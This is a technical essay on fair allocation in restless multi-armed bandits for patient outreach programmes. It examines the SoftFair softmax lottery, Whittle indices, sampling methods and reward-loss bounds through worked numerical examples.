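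In the call programme, "merit" means only how much a call would help a patient, although the word suggests that some patients are more deserving. If Asha has lapsed and her call goes to Bina instead, Asha loses more than Bina gains. Singh and colleagues note that merit can also mean need, as in disaster relief.

Under merit criteria, every preference also needs a reason. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, point out that without one, statistical uncertainty alone can lead to unequal exposure. The main alternative that Joseph and colleagues consider is statistical parity, which requires equal outcomes across groups. They argue that it can conflict with accurate prediction when groups really differ, and that it doesn't prevent discrimination against individuals. A later section covers another alternative, guaranteeing each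 arm a minimum share.

All of this depends on the values being right. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied a widely used program, not a bandit, that selected patients for extra help. It predicted health care costs instead of illness. Black patients had less access to care, and at the same risk score they were considerably sicker than White patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the finding comes from one algorithm at one medical centre. Still, it shows how a rule that accurately follows measured merit can favour the wrong people.

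Under softmax, the damage grows with c. If a programme underestimates the values of everyone in a group by 0.5, their odds of being chosen over outsiders fall by a factor of 2.7 at c = 2 and 12 at c = 5.

Zhang and Wang show that sellers or creators who fake a small total amount of feedback can cause unfair decisions in a constant fraction of rounds without changing how fast regret grows. Favouring one of two equally good arms doesn't reduce reward, so someone who monitors only reward won't notice the unfairness.

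One response is to correct the measurement. *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback* (2022) treats the bias against a group as an unknown number to estimate. If the bias hides the best choice, an algorithm that ignores it may keep choosing wrongly forever. But estimating the bias can mean making some poor choices to gather evidence. *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (2019) likewise allows for an offset in one group's measured rewards. Both depend on the bias having a simple form. Obermeyer and colleagues could detect the bias in the scores they studied because they could compare the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, which would have been impossible with cost records alone. The team later built a fairer and more accurate version of the score.

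Another response is to compare people within their own group. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) proposes selecting the candidate with the highest relative rank, so someone in the top 5% of one group would beat someone in the top 10% of another, whatever their raw scores. A bias that lowers a whole group's scores equally then has no effect. But if the groups really differ in how much they would gain, this rule can favour someone who would gain less, which Joseph and colleagues would call unfair. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) guarantees each group some exposure and allocates in proportion to merit only within each group, so a member with low measured merit can still get very little.

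None of these corrections helps Chitra, because her low index after a lapse is already accurate. Long-run values give her some protection beforehand, since the loss from a lapse raises her index while she is adhering. But once she has lapsed, Li and Varakantham's constraint requires her to have a lower chance of selection than every patient with more to gain. If the planner thinks the programme owes her something for the call she missed, the planner would have to count need as part of merit or guarantee her a share whatever her value.

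## How does SoftFair put softmax selection into a restless bandit?

SoftFair chooses patients by a softmax lottery and calculates their values assuming that the same lottery will choose patients in every later week. Li and Varakantham proposed the algorithm in their 2022 preprint, alongside the strict order criterion. The conference version, *Avoiding starvation of arms in restless multi-armed bandit* (Li and Varakantham, 2023), describes the algorithm's aim as a balance between spreading resources evenly and maximising total reward.

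In a restless bandit, a patient's value depends on the calls she will get later. Under softmax selection, those calls are assigned by a lottery in which her chances depend on her value. The planner therefore can't work out the values first and then put them into the softmax formula. SoftFair instead simulates the programme repeatedly and corrects the values as it goes.

### The steps

The planner has to know each patient's four transition probabilities and see everyone's current state. She also sets c, the budget k and the number of weeks T. The program stores one value for each patient, state and week, starting from zero. One simulated run of the whole programme is an *episode*, and each week of an episode has six steps:

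1. For each patient, use next week's stored values to calculate Q with a call and Q without one.
2. Subtract the second from the first to get the selection advantage, λ.
3. Give each patient a weight of exp(cλ), and draw k names one at a time without putting any back. Each name's chance of coming out next is its share of the weight still in the hat.
4. Work out π, each patient's chance of being among the k names.
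5. Replace the stored value of her current state with π × Q(call) + (1 − π) × Q(no call).
6. Draw everyone's next state at random, given who got a call, and go on to the next week.

In the first episode, all the stored values for the following week are zero, so λ is only the immediate rise in the chance of adhering. Each further episode carries information back one week, so the values for week 1 cannot reflect the whole programme until at least T episodes have run. This fits Li and Varakantham's remark that longer programmes converge more slowly.

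Step 5 has a weakness. The program stores a value for each of a patient's own states, but π also depends on everyone else's state that week. Every visit overwrites the old value, so the stored one reflects the states the other patients happened to be in during the latest episode. Any one of them makes little difference when there are 100 patients and c is moderate, but with a handful of patients and a large c, the stored value can change a lot from one episode to the next.

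### One update for two patients

Suppose Asha and Bina compete for one call a week, with γ = 0.8 and c = 2. It is the last week and both have lapsed. Only next week's adherence still counts, so Asha's Q is 0.5 with a call and 0.2 without, and Bina's is 0.2 with a call and 0.1 without. The differences give λ values of 0.3 for Asha and 0.1 for Bina. Asha's odds of getting the call are exp(2 × 0.2) = 1.49 to one, or a 60% chance. SoftFair stores 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.380 for Asha and, by the same calculation, 0.140 for Bina.

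In the week before the final one, both women are also in the lapsed state. The program also needs final-week values for the adhering state. An earlier episode that ended with both women adhering would have left values of 0.810 for Asha and 0.645 for Bina. The table shows the update, with rounded figures.

| | Asha | Bina |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value for the last week, lapsed / adhering | 0.380 / 0.810 | 0.140 / 0.645 |
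| Q with a call | 0.976 | 0.393 |
| Q without a call | 0.573 | 0.252 |
| λ | 0.403 | 0.140 |
| Weight, exp(2λ) | 2.24 | 1.32 |
| Chance of the call, π | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| New stored value | 0.826 | 0.305 |

Under the Whittle ranking in a long programme, Bina never got a call. Here she has a 37% chance of one.

Ordinary planning would use the larger of the two Q-values in step 5 instead of their average. For the last week, it would store 0.5 for Asha and 0.2 for Bina, a total of 0.7. This total is too high because taking the maximum separately for each patient counts the single call twice. One call can achieve at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. SoftFair's two stored values add up to 0.52, which is exactly the expected number of women adhering under the lottery. Since the π values always add up to k, the averages never include more calls than the worker can make.

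### Drawing several names

If the worker can make only one call, π is the softmax probability. With more calls, π is harder to calculate because each name drawn changes the chances of the rest. For example, suppose the worker can call two of Devi, Esha, Farah and Gita, whose values are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and c = 1. Devi has a 53% chance of being drawn first. If someone else is drawn first, Devi's share of the remaining weight goes up. Her total chance of getting a call is 84%, compared with 49% each for Esha and Farah and 19% for Gita.

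The second call more than doubles Gita's 7% chance of being chosen and makes the chances more equal. Devi is 7.4 times as likely as Gita to be chosen with one call, and 4.4 times as likely with two. Statisticians call this kind of draw *successive sampling*, and Yu (2010), in *On the inclusion probabilities in some unequal probability sampling plans without replacement*, proves that the chances per call always become more equal as the number of draws grows. A value of c that works well with ten calls a week could therefore produce much less equal chances with two.

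Li and Varakantham say that the program can find π by brute force, going through every order in which the names could be drawn. With 100 patients and ten calls there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ orders, so in practice a planner would have to estimate π, for instance by repeating the draw many times. Each draw is easy, because the Gumbel method still works if the worker calls the ten patients with the highest totals.

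### What happens near the end of a programme

Asha's λ was 0.30 in the last week and 0.40 the week before. In the same contest with Bina, it levels off at about 0.45 many weeks from the end. λ is lower near the end because a call does less good when fewer weeks remain to benefit from it.

The Whittle index also shrinks. In *Efficient Algorithms for Finite Horizon and Streaming Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, Mate, Biswas and colleagues (2022) call this *index decay* and prove that the index is lower with one round left than with any larger number. The index needn't fall every week until the end, although Li and Varakantham state that it does. They show that the value of each state falls as the end approaches, but the index depends on the gap between the two states' values, which needn't fall every week. For example, suppose a call raises a patient's chance of adhering from 0.1 to 0.8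 when she has lapsed and from 0.5 to 0.85 when she is adhering. With no discounting, her index while adhering is 0.369 with three weeks left, 0.377 with two and 0.350 with one.

SoftFair stores a separate value for each week, so λ already accounts for the end date. SoftFair also doesn't need the arms to be indexable, because it only subtracts one Q-value from another, which it can do for any arm. This is convenient because indexability can depend on extra conditions. Mate and colleagues, for example, establish it for their patients only when, at every bonus, the best policy for a single arm switches between calling and not calling at one threshold.

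Li and Varakantham also argue that Whittle methods can't be used directly when a programme has a fixed end date, because the index changes every week and takes a lot of computation to recalculate. This is a weaker reason to prefer SoftFair, because Mate and colleagues had already found a fast approximation. They calculate the index for the last round and for an endless programme, which are both easy, and draw a curve between them. For a lapsed Asha with two weeks left, the exact index is 0.42. Their simplest version, a straight line with a cap, gives 0.50, and a logistic curve gives 0.44. In a simulation with 200 new patients a day, the two versions took 0.47 and 0.49 seconds, compared with 107 seconds for an established, more exact method, and patients did about equally well. Li and Varakantham use an index of this kind as the benchmark in their experiments. The case for SoftFair therefore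 depends on its lottery, since a planner can get a fast rule for a fixed end date without one.

### Does a very large c give the best policy?

Both versions of the work call SoftFair "asymptotically optimal". For Whittle's rule, that phrase means that the reward per arm approaches the optimum as the number of arms grows. Li and Varakantham use it for the limit as c goes to infinity, where the lottery always picks the k patients with the highest λ. They state a theorem that this selection maximises long-run reward.

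The SoftFair proof writes the value of a decision as the sum of Q(call) for each patient who gets a call and Q(no call) for each of the others. If that is right, replacing someone in the top k with someone ranked lower can only lower the sum. But each patient's Q-values account for the calls she can expect in future, and giving a call to one patient leaves fewer for the others. Herlihy and colleagues likewise explain that arms sharing a budget can't simply be treated as separate problems.

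The theorem fails for Bina and Chitra. Suppose they compete for one call a week in a long programme with γ = 0.8. A call raises Bina's chance of adhering by 0.1 whatever her state, and is always worth 0.167 once its later effects are counted. Passing over Chitra therefore always brings a bonus of 0.167, because the call goes to Bina. Chitra's Whittle index is 0.63 when she is adhering, which is above that bonus, and 0.156 when she has lapsed, which is below it. The best policy is therefore to call Chitra while she is adhering and Bina whenever Chitra has lapsed.

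Under this policy, if a lapsed Chitra recovers, she gets a call every week until she lapses again, which makes recovery very valuable to her. Her λ while lapsed is 0.179, higher than Bina's 0.167, so a rule that picks the highest λ would call Chitra and depart from the best policy. Her λ includes the benefit of the later calls but not Bina's loss when those calls go to Chitra. With that loss subtracted, calling a lapsed Chitra is worth 0.155, less than calling Bina.

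The ranking would not be stable either. If Chitra got calls even when lapsed, lapsing would do her less harm, her λ would fall to 0.156, and Bina would rank above her again. The mistake is small in this case, because even calling Chitra every week would lose less than 2% of the total reward. SoftFair with a large c may well be a good rule, even though it isn't optimal.

There was a general reason to doubt the theorem: the restless bandit problem is PSPACE-hard even when the planner knows all the transition rules, as Mate and colleagues note. Li and Varakantham's argument doesn't depend on the arms having only two states, so if it were correct, sorting patients by λ would solve the general problem quickly and exactly, which is almost certainly impossible.

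### Does the lottery put sets of patients in the right order?

The fairness criterion applies to actions, and an action is the set of k patients the worker calls. Li and Varakantham require a set with a higher long-run value to have a strictly higher chance of being chosen than a set with a lower one. They argue that SoftFair meets this requirement because a set's chance rises with the sum of its members' λ values. For k = 1 the chance does rise with λ, but for larger k, drawing patients one at a time can violate the requirement.

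Take four patients with weights exp(cλ) of 10, 1, 3.2 and 3.2, and two calls. At c = 1 their λ values are 2.30, 0, 1.16 and 1.16. The first two add up to 2.30 and the last two to 2.33, so the last two should be the likelier pair. The weights in the hat add up to 17.4. The first pair can come out in two orders:

(10/17.4) × (1/7.4) + (1/17.4) × (10/16.4) = 0.078 + 0.035 = 0.113.

For the other pair, the two orders are equally likely:

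2 × (3.2/17.4) × (3.2/14.2) = 0.083.

The pair with the smaller sum is over a third more likely to be chosen. Drawing the patient with weight 10 first removes more than half of the total weight, which sharply raises everyone else's chance of getting the second call. This effect favors lopsided pairs over balanced ones.

Li and Varakantham miss this because they calculate a set's probability by multiplying its members' π values, as if the worker made a separate decision about each patient. In this example, the products for the six possible pairs add up to 1.37, so they can't be the pairs' probabilities.

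A patient with a higher λ still has a higher chance of being selected. Here the chances are 0.87 for the patient with weight 10, 0.49 for each of the two in the middle and 0.16 for the last. Yu notes that successive sampling always keeps individuals in the order of their weights. Sets that differ by only one patient are also in the right order, because replacing a patient with someone of larger weight always makes the set more likely. SoftFair does satisfy the second form of Li and Varakantham's criterion, which requires a higher λ to give a better chance of being among the k. This is arguably the form that matters to patients, since nobody has a stake in the chances of a pair as such.

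A planner who wants the stronger property can use *rejective sampling*, which Yu compares with successive sampling. The worker puts each name back after drawing it, and if any name comes up twice, she discards the whole draw and starts again. A set's chance is then proportional to the product of its members' weights, which is exp(c × the sum of their λ values), so this is softmax applied to sets. In the example, the two pairs now have chances of 0.110 and 0.113, in the right order. Yu proves that this method also spreads individual chances more evenly than successive sampling does, and in the example the chance of the patient with the smallest weight rises from 0.16 to 0.18.

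Selecting more than one arm per round also complicates the proofs. Li and Varakantham prove their bound on lost reward only for one selection per round and conjecture the general case. *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* likewise has a proof for one pull per round and only simulations for more.

### The values behind the order

The criterion also ranks actions by Q*, the expected reward if all later decisions are optimal. SoftFair ranks patients by values calculated with its own lottery making the later decisions. The two rankings can differ because a call may be worth much more to a patient who can count on further calls.

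For example, when Chitra has lapsed, her λ is 0.179 if she will get a call in every week that she is adhering, and 0.089 if she will never get another call. Suppose she is competing for a call with a patient whose λ is always 0.13. The best policy would call Chitra, because her index of 0.156 is higher. But at c = 0.5 Chitra often loses the lottery even while she is adhering, so her λ when lapsed is only about 0.12. SoftFair therefore gives her a lower chance of a call than the other patient, although Q* ranks her first.

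The difference in their chances is tiny because c is low and the two λ values are close. Still, SoftFair meets the definition of fairness only if its own values rank everyone in the optimal order. A planner could reasonably prefer SoftFair's values because they describe the programme patients will actually go through, but judging fairness by those values would be a different criterion.

### What the simulations found

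Li and Varakantham simulated 100 arms over 100 rounds, with ten selections per round, enough to select every arm ten times. They found that a Whittle rule designed for programmes without an end date never selected nearly half of the arms. They compared this rule with SoftFair at c = 2.

Their main test concerns sleep apnoea, in which a person's breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The standard treatment, continuous positive airway pressure (CPAP), uses a machine to keep the airway open with a steady flow of air, but many patients don't use it enough. Kang, Prabhu and colleagues, in *Markov models for treatment adherence in obstructive sleep apnea*, used records from CPAP machines to estimate how patients move between levels of use. Li and Varakantham reduced the levels to two, adhering and not adhering, and included one group of patients that tends to keep adhering and another that doesn't.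 They added random variation so that no two patients were identical, then simulated 100 patients for 80 rounds, with ten interventions per round.

The experiments compared SoftFair with three other rules. Random picks ten patients with equal probability. Myopic picks the ten whose chance of adhering next time would rise most if chosen. FairMyopic picks patients by a softmax lottery based on those immediate gains, ignoring later effects.

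The *intervention benefit* of a rule is

100 × (its reward − reward with no interventions) / (reward of the index rule − reward with no interventions).

A score of 0 therefore means the rule did no good, and 100 means it did as well as a Whittle rule adapted to the end date. Li and Varakantham call this benchmark the Oracle, but it is an approximation, so 100 isn't necessarily the best possible score. They measure spread by the entropy of the patients' shares of interventions. The last column converts this entropy to the effective number of patients.

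| Rule | Benefit | Entropy | Effective number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79 ± 13 | 4.56 | 96 |
| FairMyopic | 83 ± 11 | 4.50 | 90 |
| SoftFair | 93 ± 7.6 | 4.27 | 72 |
| Myopic | 98 ± 3.3 | 2.67 | 14 |

SoftFair gives up five points of benefit compared with Myopic and spreads the interventions over about five times as many patients. A simpler compromise, using Myopic about three times in four and Random otherwise, should also score around 93 if the benefits average out, but its effective number would be lower than SoftFair's, at under 40.

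The benefit scores look less impressive next to Random's 79. Choosing patients carefully can add only about 20 points in this simulation, and SoftFair gets 14 of them. Each score is an average over 50 simulations. SoftFair's ten-point lead over FairMyopic is far too large to be luck if the ± figures are standard deviations, but it could easily be luck if they are standard errors.

That lead may not show that long-run values are better than immediate ones, either. FairMyopic's lottery is flatter, with an effective number of 90 against SoftFair's 72, and a flatter lottery usually produces less benefit. It is flatter partly because immediate gains are on a smaller scale. For a lapsed Asha the immediate gain is 0.3, but without discounting her λ far from the end of a programme would be about 0.6 if she expected no more calls. The same c would then favour her twice as strongly under SoftFair.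 A cleaner comparison would adjust c until both rules had the same entropy, and then compare their benefits.

Li and Varakantham reject FairMyopic as unfair because it relies on immediate rewards, but this objection has little force on these data. They attribute Myopic's high score to the similarity of the patients' dynamics, which makes choosing by immediate gain nearly optimal. Where that holds, a lottery weighted by immediate gains can't rank many patients far from their optimal order.

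An effective number of 72 could also mean that up to 28 of the 100 patients had no intervention. Counting those patients would be the most direct measure of a method meant to prevent starvation.

In the synthetic tests, Li and Varakantham generated arms at random, subject to two conditions: an intervention always helps, and an arm in the good state is always likelier than one in the bad state to be in the good state next time. They varied one thing at a time:

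- the number of arms (10, 100 or 1,000), with a tenth of them selected each round for 50 rounds
- the budget (5, 10 or 20 selections a round), with 100 arms and 50 rounds
- the number of rounds (20, 50 or 100), with 100 arms and ten selections a round.

SoftFair's benefit was higher than that of Random, Myopic and FairMyopic throughout. It rose with the budget and was slightly higher in shorter programmes. Myopic did worse than SoftFair here but better on the CPAP data, which suggests that long-run values are worth using mainly when patients differ a lot in how long an intervention's effect lasts.

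Benefit also rose with c, as expected. The setting that Li and Varakantham label c = ∞ matched the Oracle. It always selects the arms with the highest λ, but its stored values come from updates with c = 1, so it isn't SoftFair with an infinite c. The result shows that this hybrid performs well, but it doesn't support the theorem about large c.

### Where the simulated patients differ from real ones

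All of these simulations generate the patients' behaviour from the same probabilities that the planner uses, so the planner's probabilities are always correct. Herlihy and colleagues, who also test their method on a CPAP model, concede that the assumption of fixed and known probabilities is "likely to be violated in practice". Kang and colleagues examined how the dynamics of adherence change over time, whereas Li and Varakantham keep each patient's probabilities the same for all 80 rounds. Such simulations can compare rules when the model is correct, but they can't show how much reward or fairness would suffer if it were wrong.

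The simulation also can't test one of the paper's arguments against starvation, which is that people who never hear from a health worker may not properly understand the programme, making it less effective in the long run. Being passed over 50 times affects a simulated patient only through their current state, so if neglect does lasting damage, the benefit scores understate the lottery's value.

Li and Varakantham also had to assume the effect of an intervention. They took the patients' ordinary behaviour from CPAP records, then added a random improvement of 5% to 50% to represent text messages, remote monitoring or telephone support. Even a badly aimed intervention therefore helps every simulated patient who receives it, which helps to explain how Random can score 79. In the ARMMAN field trial, by contrast, calling mothers in turn had no clear effect. If real programmes are more like the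 trial, spreading calls widely could lose far more than the five to seven points SoftFair lost here.

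## How are the value functions and the reward loss bounded?

A softmax lottery earns less than the best policy, so a planner may want to bound the loss before running it. For a single draw, the loss is at most ln(n)/c, by the entropy argument given earlier. Over many rounds, each draw also affects the states that later draws start from. The standard method is to bound the loss from one draw and then bound the total over all rounds. Li and Varakantham use this method to prove a guarantee for SoftFair. Their proof has a gap that matters only when the lottery gives nearly equal chances. Even with the gap repaired, the guarantee is too loose to help a planner choose c.

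### The range of Q

Suppose each of n patients earns one point in a week if she adheres and none if she doesn't. The total for a week is then between 0 and n. If everyone adheres every week, the discounted total is

S = n + γn + γ²n + … = n + γS,

so S = n/(1−γ). If nobody ever adheres, the total is 0. Every Q-value therefore lies between 0 and n/(1−γ), whatever the state, the first action and the later policy. With 100 patients and γ = 0.95, the range is 0 to 2,000.

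Li and Varakantham prove the same bound by induction. If no value exceeds n/(1−γ) before an update, then none exceeds n + γn/(1−γ) = n/(1−γ) after it. Because the values stay within a fixed range, softmax also gives every arm a minimum selection probability, though a very small one.

### How small losses add up

A *Bellman operator* is a recipe that turns one table of Q-values into another by looking one round further ahead. The ordinary one is

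new Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the expected value of [the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′],

where R is the expected reward this round and s′ is the next state. Repeating it leads to Q*, the values under the best policy. The softmax version replaces the largest Q(s′, a′) with the average that the lottery would earn. For Devi, Esha, Farah and Gita at c = 1, the ordinary version would carry back a value of 2 and the softmax version 1.46.

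If all the values start at zero, k softmax updates give the expected reward of a k-round programme. After the first round, each choice is drawn at random with softmax probabilities based on the values for the remaining rounds. The softmax values can't exceed those from the ordinary operator, because softmax averages over the choices while the ordinary operator takes the maximum.

Suppose that the average falls short of the maximum by at most η in any state. Let e be the largest shortfall so far between the softmax values and the ordinary ones. The next softmax update loses up to η by averaging and up to e by starting from lower values, and γ discounts both losses, so the new shortfall is at most γ(e + η). If the shortfall starts at zero, it is at most γη after one update, (γ + γ²)η after two, and never more than γη/(1−γ). If the first choice is also made by softmax, the bound increases by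 η to η/(1−γ). With γ = 0.95, the total loss is at most 20η.

The argument requires a separate value for every combination of patients' states, but SoftFair stores values only for each patient's own states. The theorem therefore applies to an ideal version of the calculation, and nobody has proved how much SoftFair's version can differ from it.

### SoftFair's bound and its source

For one selection per round, Li and Varakantham put the one-round loss at no more than (n−1)/(2+c) and the long-run loss at no more than

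(n−1) / [(2+c)(1−γ)].

They adapted the proof from Song and colleagues, whose own bound on the one-round loss has a second term:

(n−1) × the larger of 1/(2+c) and 2Qmax/(1+exp(c)).

Qmax is the largest possible reward in a round divided by 1−γ. The second term comes from the way the proof handles large differences in value. Write δ for the gap between the best arm's value and another arm's. That other arm contributes at most

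δ / (1 + exp(cδ))

to the loss, which is exactly what it would contribute if it and the best arm were the only two. When δ is at most 1, this is no more than 1/(2+c), because exp(cδ) is at least 1 + cδ. When δ is above 1, that step fails, so Song and colleagues replace exp(cδ) with the smaller exp(c) and δ with the largest gap they allow, 2Qmax.

Li and Varakantham keep only the first case. They write that "intuitively" the gaps lie between 0 and 1, although a corollary in the same paper allows gaps of up to n/(1−γ). Gaps above 1 are possible because one call can lead to several extra weeks of adherence.

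The bound fails even with two arms. Suppose the gap between them is 2 and c = 0.5. Softmax then picks the worse arm with probability 1/(1+exp(1)) = 0.27, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.27 = 0.54, which exceeds the bound of (n−1)/(2+c) = 0.40.

The repair starts by setting x = cδ, which makes an arm's contribution (1/c) × x/(1+exp(x)). The function x/(1+exp(x)) rises from zero, peaks at about 0.278 when x is 1.28, and then falls. Each arm therefore contributes at most 0.278/c, however large its gap. When c is at least about 0.77, this is no more than 1/(2+c), so SoftFair's one-round bound holds for all gaps. The long-run bound follows, because the summation relies only on the one-round bound.

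With more arms, the bound holds for even smaller values of c. For 100 arms, the largest loss is 2.63/c, and it occurs when one arm is better than 99 equal ones by 3.63/c. This loss exceeds (n−1)/(2+c) only if c is below about 0.055. The mistake therefore affects only lotteries that are close to uniform for the gaps in question, and SoftFair's main experiments used c = 2.

### A bound that grows with the logarithm

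Pan, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Boltzmann Softmax Updates*, prove a different limit on the long-run loss:

ln(n) / [c(1−γ)].

The derivation starts from the one-round entropy bound and adds up the losses in the same way. It requires no assumption about the gaps. The table compares the limits for n = 100, c = 2 and γ = 0.95.

| Limit on the loss | One round | Long run |
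|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, both terms | 47,000 | 900,000 |
| Li and Varakantham | 24.75 | 495 |
| Pan and colleagues | 2.30 | 46 |
| Exact worst case for one round, added up | 1.31 | 26 |

Since no value can exceed 2,000, the limit of 900,000 is useless here. Keeping the second term makes the theorem correct, but the limit is too large to be informative in a problem with large values. The logarithmic limit is less than a tenth of SoftFair's, and the difference widens with more arms. Going from 100 arms to 200 doubles SoftFair's limit but raises the logarithmic limit only from 46 to 53. SoftFair's formula does better when there are very few arms. With two arms, its limit is the smaller one for c from 0.77, where the formula becomes valid, to about 4.5.

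### More than one selection per round

For k selections, Li and Varakantham conjecture that the long-run loss is at most

(n−k) / [(2+c)(1−γ)].

The formula gives the right answer when k = n, since a planner who selects everyone can't choose wrongly. But it can fail when k = n − 1. Suppose there are ten patients and nine calls a week. Nine of the patients adhere in exactly the weeks when they get a call, and the tenth always adheres, so the best policy never calls the tenth. At c = 2, drawing nine names one at a time includes the tenth patient 31% of the time, and each time someone else misses a call that would have worked. The loss is therefore 0.31 a week, which exceeds the conjectured bound of 0.25.

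Li and Varakantham were considering budgets much smaller than n, where the formula is so loose that this example doesn't cast doubt on it. Still, a planner doesn't need the conjecture, because the bound of Pan and colleagues applies to any list of actions, and each possible set of k patients can count as one action. For ten patients out of 100, the logarithm of the number of possible sets is 30.5. If the lottery gives each set a weight of exp(c × the set's value), the long-run loss is at most 30.5/[c(1−γ)]. For c = 2 and γ = 0.95, that is 305, compared with 450 under the conjecture.

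This applies to softmax over whole sets, which rejective sampling produces when the patients' values add up. SoftFair draws patients one at a time, but its one-round loss has an equally simple limit if the values add up. At the third draw, for example, the best remaining patient is at least as good as the third-best overall, so the draw loses at most ln(n)/c relative to that third-best patient. The same reasoning applies to every draw, so the total loss for k draws is at most k × ln(n)/c.

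### What the guarantee is worth

Most of the range of 2,000 doesn't depend on the calls, because patients adhere some of the time without them and one call a week can't change much for 100 people. A loss of 46 is about 2% of the full range, but a larger share of the part the calls can affect.

With γ now 0.95, a call to Asha when she has lapsed is worth 0.57 weeks of adherence if she gets no more calls afterwards. A policy's benefit over making no calls is the discounted sum of what each call would add if none followed it. If no patient ever has more than 0.57 weeks to gain from a call with none after it, one call a week can bring at most 0.57/(1 − 0.95) = 11.4 weeks of adherence in total. A planner who made no calls would lose no more than 11.4 weeks, yet the logarithmic bound on softmax's loss is 46. The bound is true, but it doesn't rule out losing everything the programme could achieve.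 For it to fall below 11.4, c would have to be above 8.

Actual losses can be far smaller, because they eventually shrink exponentially as c rises. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves this for planning with an entropy bonus, and gives a lower bound on the loss that almost matches the upper bound. The rate depends on the smallest advantage of a best action over an inferior one. In a programme with 100 patients, some nearly alike, that advantage may be tiny, in which case the loss starts to fall exponentially only at very high c. A planner who knows the transition probabilities would learn more from simulating the lottery at several values of c than from any of these formulas.

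The experiments on SoftFair fall outside the long-run bounds altogether. They used γ = 1, which makes 1/(1−γ) infinite. With a fixed end date there is an easy replacement, because the adding-up argument works one round at a time. Over T rounds the loss is at most

(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) × ln(n)/c,

which is T × ln(n)/c when γ = 1. The range of Q becomes 0 to nT. For 100 patients, 80 rounds and c = 2, the limit is 184 out of 8,000 with one selection per round. With ten selections, as in the sleep apnoea test, the version for sets gives 1,219. That would permit a loss of about 1.5 adherent periods for each of the 800 interventions. In the simulation itself, SoftFair lost about 7% of the benchmark's benefit.

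### Why the values may never settle

The ordinary Bellman operator is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to two tables of values shrinks the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same answer from any starting point. The operator is a contraction because the maximum is a *non-expansion*, which means that if no value changes by more than 1, neither does the maximum.

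The softmax average lacks this property. At c = 1, two actions worth 2 and 0 have an average of 1.76. If the first action's value rises by 1, to 3, the average rises by 1.10, to 2.86. The extra 0.10 comes from picking the better action more often. Discounting can cancel this effect. With two actions, the average can magnify a change by at most 20%, so the updates still converge for any c if γ is below 0.83. But with 100 actions, it can magnify a change more than 2.5-fold.

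Asadi and Littman built what they believe is the first published example in which the softmax updates have two stable fixed points. The example has two states and two actions, with γ = 0.98 and c = 16.55. Some updates move the values away from both fixed points, and progress between the two is extremely slow. SARSA, a learning algorithm that repeats the softmax update using noisy experience, kept moving from one fixed point to the other.

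Two stable answers are possible because the values and the lottery reinforce each other. If an action looks good, later lotteries will choose it more often, which can make the states that lead to it more valuable. In an allocation problem, patients' chances could then depend on the numbers the planner happened to start with rather than on anything about the patients.

A low c prevents this. Nair (2025) proves in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* that if every value changes by at most ε, no arm's chance of selection changes by more than cε/2. That is half the sensitivity that convergence analyses typically assume. The average can still magnify a change in the values, because even a small shift in the chances matters when the values are far apart. If the values of the actions in any state differ by at most Δ, the average magnifies a change by a factor of at most 1 + cΔ/2, so convergence is guaranteed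 when γ(1 + cΔ/2) is below 1. For γ = 0.95 and Δ = 1, this requires c below about 0.105, so the guarantee covers only nearly uniform selection. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) also gives softmax with a low c as a way to meet a known condition for SARSA to converge.

### Why the loss stays bounded anyway

The adding-up argument doesn't depend on convergence, because it compares the softmax values with the ordinary ones after each update. Song and colleagues point out that their bound therefore doesn't contradict the negative results. The softmax values may keep changing forever, but in the long run they stay within a fixed distance below Q*. In the example with 100 arms, that distance is 46 points. Some results on learning have the same form. *Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) describes a learning rule with softmax exploration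 that is guaranteed to reach a bounded set of values, but not to converge to a single point.

A limit on reward loss does little to ensure fairness here. At c = 2, a one-point change in the gap between two patients' values changes the odds of choosing one over the other by a factor of 7.4. Two sets of values could both lie well inside a 46-point band and still give a patient very different chances of being chosen.

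This problem does not arise when the programme has a fixed end date. The planner sets the values after the last round to zero and works backwards, calculating each round's values once. The values therefore do not need to converge, and they are unique for any c. This favours exact softmax planning for programmes like those SoftFair was designed for, although SoftFair's own stored values can still fluctuate from one episode to the next.

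### What mellowmax repairs

For programmes without an end date, Asadi and Littman propose replacing the softmax average with *mellowmax*:

mm(v) = ln[(exp(ωv₁) + … + exp(ωvₙ))/n] / ω.

The parameter ω has a similar role to c. Mellowmax is close to the plain mean when ω is near zero and approaches the maximum as ω becomes very large. If every value rises by at most d, every exponential grows by a factor of at most exp(ωd), so mellowmax rises by at most d. This makes mellowmax a non-expansion, so the updates have a single solution.

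Mellowmax gives a single number, but a lottery needs a probability for each patient. To get these probabilities, Asadi and Littman find the value of c in each state at which the softmax average equals mellowmax. For our four patients with ω = 1, mellowmax is 1.24, which corresponds to c = 0.49. Softmax with this c would give Devi a 38% chance and Gita a 14% chance.

The repair makes the rule less fair, because c now changes with the state. If Esha and Farah leave the list, c falls from 0.49 to 0.46, and Devi's odds against Gita fall from 2.66 to 2.53, although neither patient has changed. The rule therefore loses the independence of irrelevant alternatives that softmax has when c is fixed. A planner could not set how much a week of adherence counts in a patient's favour, because that amount would change from week to week.

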